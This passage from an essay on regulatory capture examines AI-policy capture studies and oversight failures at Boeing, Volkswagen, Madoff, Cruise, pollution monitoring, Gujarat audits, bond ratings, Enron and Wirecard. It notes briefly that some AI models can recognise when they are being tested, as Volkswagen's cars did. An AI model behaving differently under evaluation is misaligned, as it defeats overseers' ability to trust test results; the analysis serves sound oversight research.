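The interviewees' answers fit some theories of capture better than others. In Stigler's theory, established firms want strict rules that shut out competitors, but most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition. Interviewees hardly mentioned the tactic Wagner describes, in which companies flood regulators with paper, perhaps because there were few rules on general-purpose AI to comment on. Companies withholding information, the opposite tactic, came up in nine interviews. Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some saw no major problem yet, while others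 expected one once officials had written rules and companies wanted to hire the people who understood them.

Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that it had been captured. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness, so they had no common standard of the public interest for judging a policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list probably affected which channels they mentioned. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI, so they could reveal little about how enforcers behave.

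*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, the revolving door, disregard of existing laws and exaggerated claims about technology. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common kinds involved influence over public debate and the evasion or disputed interpretation of laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation.

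The choice of articles had a large effect on the counts. The team took 25 articles from a collection that its own experts had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found these by searching for AI policy and filtering for words such as "regulat", "antitrust" and the names of large companies. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% of the experts' articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. Neither group shows how common these practices are, since one came from people already interested in capture and the other from a few newsworthy months.

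The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They then talked through the differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This can correct oversights, but it doesn't show that another pair of readers would reach the same total.

Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company can ignore copyright law without influencing any regulator, and a chief executive who complains about red tape may persuade nobody. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, though they urge policymakers and the public to treat it as an emergency. The count supports the more modest conclusion that news reports describe AI companies using many of the methods that the tobacco, oil and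 drug industries used before them.

Interviews can reveal private dinners and unrecorded conversations, but interviewees may not know why an official made a decision, and they may repeat one another's suspicions. Journalists can document a donation or a new job, but they are less likely to notice that a regulator has gradually adopted an industry's assumptions, because there is no single event to report. Both methods are therefore better at finding attempts to influence policy than at showing that they worked. They may also miss forms of capture that involve no dishonesty.

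Tracing a particular rule from draft to enforcement would provide better evidence. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI weakened its human rights protections until they became optional. Anyone can compare the drafts to check whether the protections were weakened. To find out whether companies caused the change, an investigator would need their submissions, the records of their meetings and the officials' reasons for each revision. The Fukushima commission had to use its legal powers to get similar records.

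## What happens when the watched party supplies the evidence?

After some serious failures of oversight, legislators, prosecutors and inspectors general have obtained internal records showing what the overseer knew when it gave its approval. Such records exist for a Boeing airliner, Volkswagen's diesel cars, Bernard Madoff's investment business and a driverless taxi in San Francisco. In all four cases, an American regulator relied on something the watched party had supplied or could control, and the truth came out another way.

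### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new American-built airliner before anyone may sell or fly it in the United States. The law lets the agency pass much of this work to the manufacturer's own staff, an arrangement known as *delegated oversight*. Regulators around the world use it because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorized representatives" while Boeing still paid and supervised them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked for the MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner. The FAA had intended delegation for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that its own engineers could focus on what was new or critical to safety.

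In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An expert panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes counted 45 people in the office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 of them were engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 authorized representatives to oversee.

The work the FAA first kept and then handed over included safety documents on new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they made its nose pitch up. MCAS corrected this by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single external sensor, although the aircraft had two.

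The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. In July it published a report on training, which let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX after a few hours of lessons on a computer or tablet. The report did not mention MCAS, so US airlines' manuals and training materials didn't either. In August 2018 the agency announced in a fact sheet that the death rate in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. That decline was a fair reason to trust the aircraft already in service but weak evidence about a new one.

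On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on that aircraft's flight the day before, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. That flight's captain listed the warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Nobody independent of Boeing had found the danger before the first crash.

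Boeing had told different parts of the FAA different things. One group in the agency decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training its pilots need. According to the Justice Department's January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, company employees told the training group in June 2015 that MCAS could operate only in a high-speed, corkscrew-like turn that an airliner would not perform in normal service. Boeing later extended the software to nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including take-off and landing speeds. It disclosed this to staff who judged airworthiness, but not to the training group.

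In November 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots, whose team was responsible for keeping the training group informed, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man corrected the mistake. A week later, Boeing returned the group's draft report and asked it to delete a reference to MCAS, saying the software worked only outside normal flight. The pilot repeated the request in January. They had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because airlines would have found the MAX much less attractive if the FAA had required full flight simulator training.

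Deception is only part of the explanation, because other people at the FAA did hear about MCAS. Boeing officials mentioned the software at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to an inspector general's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, obtained by the House committee, include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's authorized representatives agreed with a plan to describe it as an addition to an existing system. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general also found that FAA staff involved in test flights knew of the later change to MCAS, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

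Some of the FAA's representatives knew of warning signs, so delegation should have helped. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew about this test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company that also did not reach the FAA. They were about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, which later played a central part in both crashes.

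Boeing's survey that year suggests one reason. Of the representatives who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They could see the work closely as they inspected it for the regulator, but Boeing still set their pay.

The House committee blamed regulatory capture. It documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it represents one party's judgement, though they drew on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The Justice Department blamed two technical pilots and considered the misconduct neither widespread nor assisted by senior management. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the failure. The training group acted on false information, which could have misled even officials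 committed entirely to the public interest. Capture is a more plausible explanation for how much the agency delegated, but a shortage of engineers would also have led it to delegate more.

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. An auditor who checked only whether both had followed the process would have found no problem with the certification.

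The FAA had received warnings about its checks on delegated staff. In 2015 the inspector general found that the checks often turned up paperwork errors, not threats to safety. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA engineers and other safety staff wrote that audits after certification were unlikely to find an unsafe design. But the FAA had delegated work for more than 50 years, and American airlines suffered only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The MAX is stronger evidence against delegating novel, safety-critical work to people with no clear duty to report bad news than against delegation in general.

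### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board judged Volkswagen's diesel cars by exhaust measurements from standard laboratory tests, which were better evidence than the company's word. A manufacturer could sell a model that passed, and buyers could reasonably take a pass as assurance that the car was fairly clean.

Volkswagen controlled how its cars behaved during emissions tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* explains that software in the engine detected an official test and turned on certain pollution controls. In normal driving, the software turned them off, which could improve performance and fuel economy. Regulators call such software a *defeat device*. Software can recognise a laboratory test quite easily, for example because the wheels turn on rollers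 while nobody moves the steering wheel.

The laboratory's instruments worked properly, but the cars' software made the engines run more cleanly during tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide, according to a summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software would have recognised those too. Some AI models can now also recognise when they are being tested.

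The evidence that exposed the scheme came from outside the regulatory system. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. The researchers drove three cars in California with a measuring system on board and found excess nitrogen oxides from two of them, both Volkswagens. The third car's result made it less likely that the instrument was reading too high. Three cars were too few to show how common the problem was, but enough to show that the laboratory test could miss very large excess emissions.

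The researchers used cars that anyone could buy and an instrument that Volkswagen did not control, so they did not need the company's software, records or permission. The regulators could have done the same years earlier if they had asked whether their test would detect a car that behaved differently when it was not being tested.

Even good evidence did not settle the matter quickly. The council reported the results to both regulators in May 2014. Volkswagen had learned of them in March, according to Automotive Fleet. The company offered false explanations, and the EPA did not accuse it publicly until September 2015. In the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, prosecutors announced that the company would plead guilty to three felonies and that it had lied and obstructed justice to further the scheme. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties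 and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Volkswagen also admitted in its plea agreement that the prosecutors' account of the facts was true, so the main events are not in dispute.

### Madoff's examiners

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, claimed to earn steady profits for his clients by trading shares and options. He was running a *Ponzi scheme*, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, and the trades on his clients' statements were fictitious. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, examined or investigated his firm five times without discovering the fraud.

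The SEC's inspector general spent months investigating why the agency had missed the fraud and published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Passages quoted in Corporate Law and Governance (2009) describe detailed and substantive complaints that the SEC received over many years. The agency responded with three examinations and two investigations, but never carried out a "thorough and competent" one. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* called the incompetence almost unbelievable.

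The staff relied largely on Madoff's own records and explanations, and did not verify his supposed trades with independent third parties. Such a check is fairly simple in principle. A broker who has bought shares for clients must hold them somewhere, and in the United States a central depository normally records them. An examiner can compare the depository's figure with the broker's without understanding his strategy or deciding whether his profits are plausible. A similar failure to confirm balances directly with a bank later helped the German payments company Wirecard conceal its fraud.

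When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm. The SEC never certified that his business was sound, but its visits gave him much the same benefit, because investors could easily infer that an agency with legal powers had looked for fraud and found none. They could not know that nobody had confirmed the trades. Some of them probably trusted him more than they would have if the SEC had never come.

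All five reviews relied on Madoff's own records, so the fifth added little to the first, even though five sounded more impressive than one.

Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than he had and he confessed. Complaints to the SEC could have exposed it much sooner, since they gave the agency independent reasons to doubt his records. The SEC had the authority to investigate but did not do so properly.

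The inspector general found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection with the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work. That counts against the simplest account of capture, in which an official expects money or a job, but it doesn't rule out deference. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and junior examiners may have found it hard to suspect him of theft. But inexperience and poor planning could have produced the same mistakes.

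### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Legal Newsline reports that the taxi hit her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes, so it depended first on what Cruise chose to write. Cruise's written report and a verbal summary both left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also tried to show NHTSA a video of the crash, but technical difficulties spoiled the presentation. The video did show what had happened, so Cruise's staff were not trying to hide every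 trace of it, but their written report would have badly misled a reader about the crash.

California's regulators received a similar account. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the taxi stopped, before the dragging began. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department said it learned of the taxi's second movement from another government agency and then asked for the full footage. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Until then, the public could take the permits as a sign that the state considered the cars safe enough for public roads.

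Cruise's written report described a collision and a stop, which seemed like a complete account. Nothing in it suggested that the car had moved again, so an official with no other reason to suspect this would not have thought to ask, even if they were wary of omissions. The two regulators came closer to the truth by comparing what they had each seen, even though all the footage came from Cruise.

Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation and would pay $500,000, prosecutors announced in November 2024 in the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In exchange for the company's cooperation, the government put off prosecuting it under an agreement that Claims Journal (2024) reports will last three years. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying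 about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* adds that Cruise must send prosecutors annual reports and that officials credited it for a prompt internal investigation. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and California's utilities regulator imposed a $112,500 penalty. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than any of these penalties, because the company halted its driverless service across the country within days of the suspension.

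### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

Volkswagen's software is an extreme example of good behaviour during a test. A study of American air pollution found a milder version across whole regions, with no secret device. Under the Clean Air Act, many official monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, or about 61 days a year. The schedule is public, so local governments and factories can find out in advance which days will be monitored.

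Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellites to study the air on unmonitored days. A satellite can estimate particles in the air whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. The design relies on a six-day schedule having no natural link with pollution. The monitored day moves through the week, falling on a Monday as often as on a Sunday, and the weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle. If nobody reacted to the schedule, the air should on average have been equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

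The air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. The average difference was under 2%, but it was larger where the incentive to reduce pollution was stronger. Most of the difference came from short-term reductions on monitored days, especially during periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. According to the American Economic Association, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. Counties with large gaps also tended to have more wood-product manufacturing and mining. This correlation doesn't prove that those industries timed their emissions, but inspectors could sensibly start with them.

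Local governments appear to have taken part. Zou found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which came every sixth day. Concern for residents' health alone would give a city no reason to favor those days. The warnings can reduce pollution by persuading people to drive less, and a small reduction on monitored days could be enough to keep a city near the legal limit from failing.

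A local government that runs a monitor can also influence the results by switching it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou compared gaps in monitors' records with days on which the authorities had forecast bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that people suspected officials of shutting down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then searched more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Accidental breakdowns shouldn't be more common on days when the authorities expect a bad reading.

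More frequent measurement or an unpredictable schedule would reduce the first problem, but neither would stop an operator from turning off the machine. To deal with that, the federal regulator needs a second source that the operator can't control, such as the satellites, or a rule that treats a missing reading on a bad day as a high one.

### Lack of access, lack of effort and lies

Boeing, Volkswagen, Madoff and Cruise all misled their regulators. The cases differ more in what the regulator could have found out for itself.

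| Overseer | Could it have found the problem? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| FAA training group | Only with help from Boeing or from colleagues | Boeing's technical pilots hid the change to MCAS |
| FAA airworthiness staff | Probably, from material that Boeing and the agency held | Heavy delegation, few engineers and poor communication |
| EPA and California Air Resources Board | Yes, by testing cars on the road | The cars could recognise the standard test |
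| SEC | Yes, by asking third parties | Examiners did not make the check |
| NHTSA and California's regulators | Yes, once they had the full video | Cruise left out the dragging |

Lack of access mattered most for the FAA's training group, which had no practical way to discover that the software had changed and did not match Boeing's description. Cruise's regulators also lacked access at first, but only for days. The SEC most clearly failed to use the access it had. More documents from Madoff would not have helped its examiners, since he could have invented those too. The emissions regulators fall in between. They were free to measure cars on the road, but their usual procedure gave them no reason to, and every car that passed made the procedure look sound.

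Overseers also need a reason to look harder when somebody lies well. They had one in two of the cases, because the SEC received complaints and the emissions regulators received the road measurements. The FAA's representatives at Boeing could have given a similar warning, but they would have had to criticise their own employer's product.

The penalties varied enormously, and some were small compared with what was at stake. Prosecutors set Boeing's criminal fine at $243.6 million, the amount the company estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. That fine alone is too small to deter a company that has a fair chance of escaping detection. Boeing also agreed to provide $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. If the chance of having to pay the full $2.5 billion was more than about one in ten, concealment would have lost the company money on average. But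 most of that money was compensation for the crashes and the grounding that followed, so Boeing would have paid far less if officials had discovered the lie before anyone died.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later, PBS reported, the department reached a new deal that would let Boeing avoid prosecution, although some victims' relatives had pressed for a public trial.

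Investigators studied these four cases closely because something had already gone badly wrong. The cases are therefore good evidence of how supplied evidence can mislead an overseer, but poor evidence of how often it does, because they leave out lies that regulators caught early and lies that nobody has discovered yet. Zou's study is more informative about frequency because the satellites covered the monitored areas whether or not anybody suspected cheating there.

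## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Boeing set the pay of the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. An outside auditor is more independent than those employees, but in most industries the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient rival. It is hard to tell from scandals how much this temptation matters, because a failed audit can have many causes. Better evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed the terms on which auditors worked and then measured the pollution independently.

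### The Gujarat trial

The Gujarat High Court set up the state's environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

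*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

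The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a reformed system, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
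- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked readings at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know anyone might repeat their readings there. The researchers could therefore compare what ordinary auditors reported with what a second team found.

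Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73% of all plants were at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, so the auditors had reported at most roughly one in eight of the violations. They had also failed to identify some plants as very clean, which suggests that many of them wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

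The trial's estimates for all eight air and water pollutants together imply the following:

| Share of readings | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform thus raised the auditors' detection rate from at most 35% to at most 86%. At least a third of the readings that showed a plant within the limit were wrong under the ordinary system, compared with about 8% under the reformed one. These figures are the most favourable to the auditors, because any false alarms would mean that they missed more of the real violations.

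By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once. A given firm tended to report more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the reformed system.

The plants cut their pollution in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the reformed audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or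 cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated reduction. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

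The trial tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much central payment achieved alone. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably do little without the others. Even with fees paid from a central pool, a lenient auditor would attract more work if plants could still choose their auditors. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could go on inventing figures and either keep the higher fee or share it with the plant.

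There are some clues about which parts of the reform helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses helped, though the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they thought a second team might check those plants too.

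Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The reform depended on a regulator willing to punish, since accurate reports would have given the plants little reason to clean up if the regulator never acted on them. In the year before the trial, about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits had their utilities disconnected.

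### Factory audits and bond ratings

Two studies without random assignment come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 to check for brands whether their suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent did.

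Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a drop from an average of 6.5 to 5.9. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and people at the auditing company told the researchers that a factory's record did not influence the choice. Still, the payer was not assigned at random. Nobody re-inspected the factories to check the audits either, so the study doesn't show how many violations auditors missed under either arrangement.

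Who paid was one of several influences on how many violations auditors found. Audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before, and teams with more training found more violations. A brand that paid for every audit itself but kept sending the same poorly trained auditors would still miss violations. Missed violations can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

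Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, offer a second comparison. They used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

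*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers for ratings, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why the gap closed.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the temptation to raise them was greater, because the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Investors accept lower interest on a bond that looks safer, so the rise reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer of a typical bond in the study $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

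A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) reinterprets the same episode, arguing that a company may tell an agency more in private when the two have a contract, and that better information might justify higher ratings. Bonsall found that the agencies' optimism about the companies that paid them predicted higher profits later. Agencies paid by issuers also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors.

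The two findings can both be true. When the issuer pays, the agency may get more information, but its judgement may also be biased if a large fee is at stake. An overseer that is no longer paid by the party it watches could therefore lose some of that party's cooperation, unless the law gives the overseer a right to the information.

Changing the payer can also introduce a new bias. An investor who already owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment that gives preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the ratings their investor clients prefer. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a slanted rating.

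### Enron and the regulator of auditors

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships run by its own finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because it was so risky. One recorded in an email that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and Andersen kept Enron as a client.

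In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. Enron's fees gave Andersen a strong motive to be lenient, but a different payer might not have prevented the failure, since Enron's managers also hid facts from the auditors.

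Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. More than a decade later, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that this restriction was working. The act also made a committee of the company's board, not its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees. Three former chairmen of the SEC asked Congress to make companies change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress declined.

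The act's main new institution was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that decides who may audit American public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. It gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms that dislike its findings can't reduce its income by switching to another inspector. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

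Each year the PCAOB's inspectors examine a selection of audits for serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all the firms inspected, they found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially misstated, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte. At the plant in the boiler town, it would mean that the inspector had signed her letter without reading enough of the log, whether or not the pressure was safe.

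The most recent results for the largest firms were published on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young (EY), 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The combined rate for these four firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

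The biggest change was at EY, where deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and had focused on improving it.

The PCAOB changed over the same period. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Against this background, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the audits had improved or the inspections had become more lenient.

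According to the post's calculation, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the four firms' latest one about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Firms see draft findings before publication and can ask the board to remove them. The 2025 reports on all four firms had the same date, but the 2026 reports were spread over nine weeks, possibly because some firms had challenged their findings. The post presents this explanation as speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

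The poor results at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, but the post's suspicion concerns only the biggest and most influential firms. Steady improvement over the previous two years makes some further progress plausible. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October staff report that found continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. But that report comes from the same inspectors, so it can't show whether they had become less strict.

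Companies that use these auditors could find out more, because the PCAOB allows an audit firm to tell a client's audit committee about unpublished findings. The committee could ask which ones were in the draft report but not the final one. As of late 2026, the PCAOB was still inspecting auditors. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had announced plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

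Even when payment reforms give an overseer a secure source of money, it may still depend on whoever controls its budget. Congress made the PCAOB financially independent of the audit firms' goodwill, but the SEC can still change its leaders and shrink its staff.

### Wirecard and its critics

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies at the time. EY had approved its accounts every year for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the accounts for 2019 because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed. Wirecard had claimed that trustees held the money in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the account documents were false and Wirecard was not a client. The company then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency.

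The missing sum was about a quarter of the assets Wirecard claimed to have. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of directly asking a bank in Singapore about large balances Wirecard said it held there. The SEC's examiners had made a similar mistake with Madoff. EY said the fraud was elaborate and designed to deceive it. That may be true, but the fraud collapsed within days when EY finally got answers from the Philippine banks.

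Outsiders had warned about Wirecard much earlier. The Financial Times published doubts about the company's accounts from 2015, and in early 2019 it reported allegations by a whistleblower in the Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, treated the critics as a threat to the market. In February 2019 it banned investors for two months from adding to their bets that Wirecard's shares would fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint accusing journalists and traders of manipulating the market. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists after the company collapsed.

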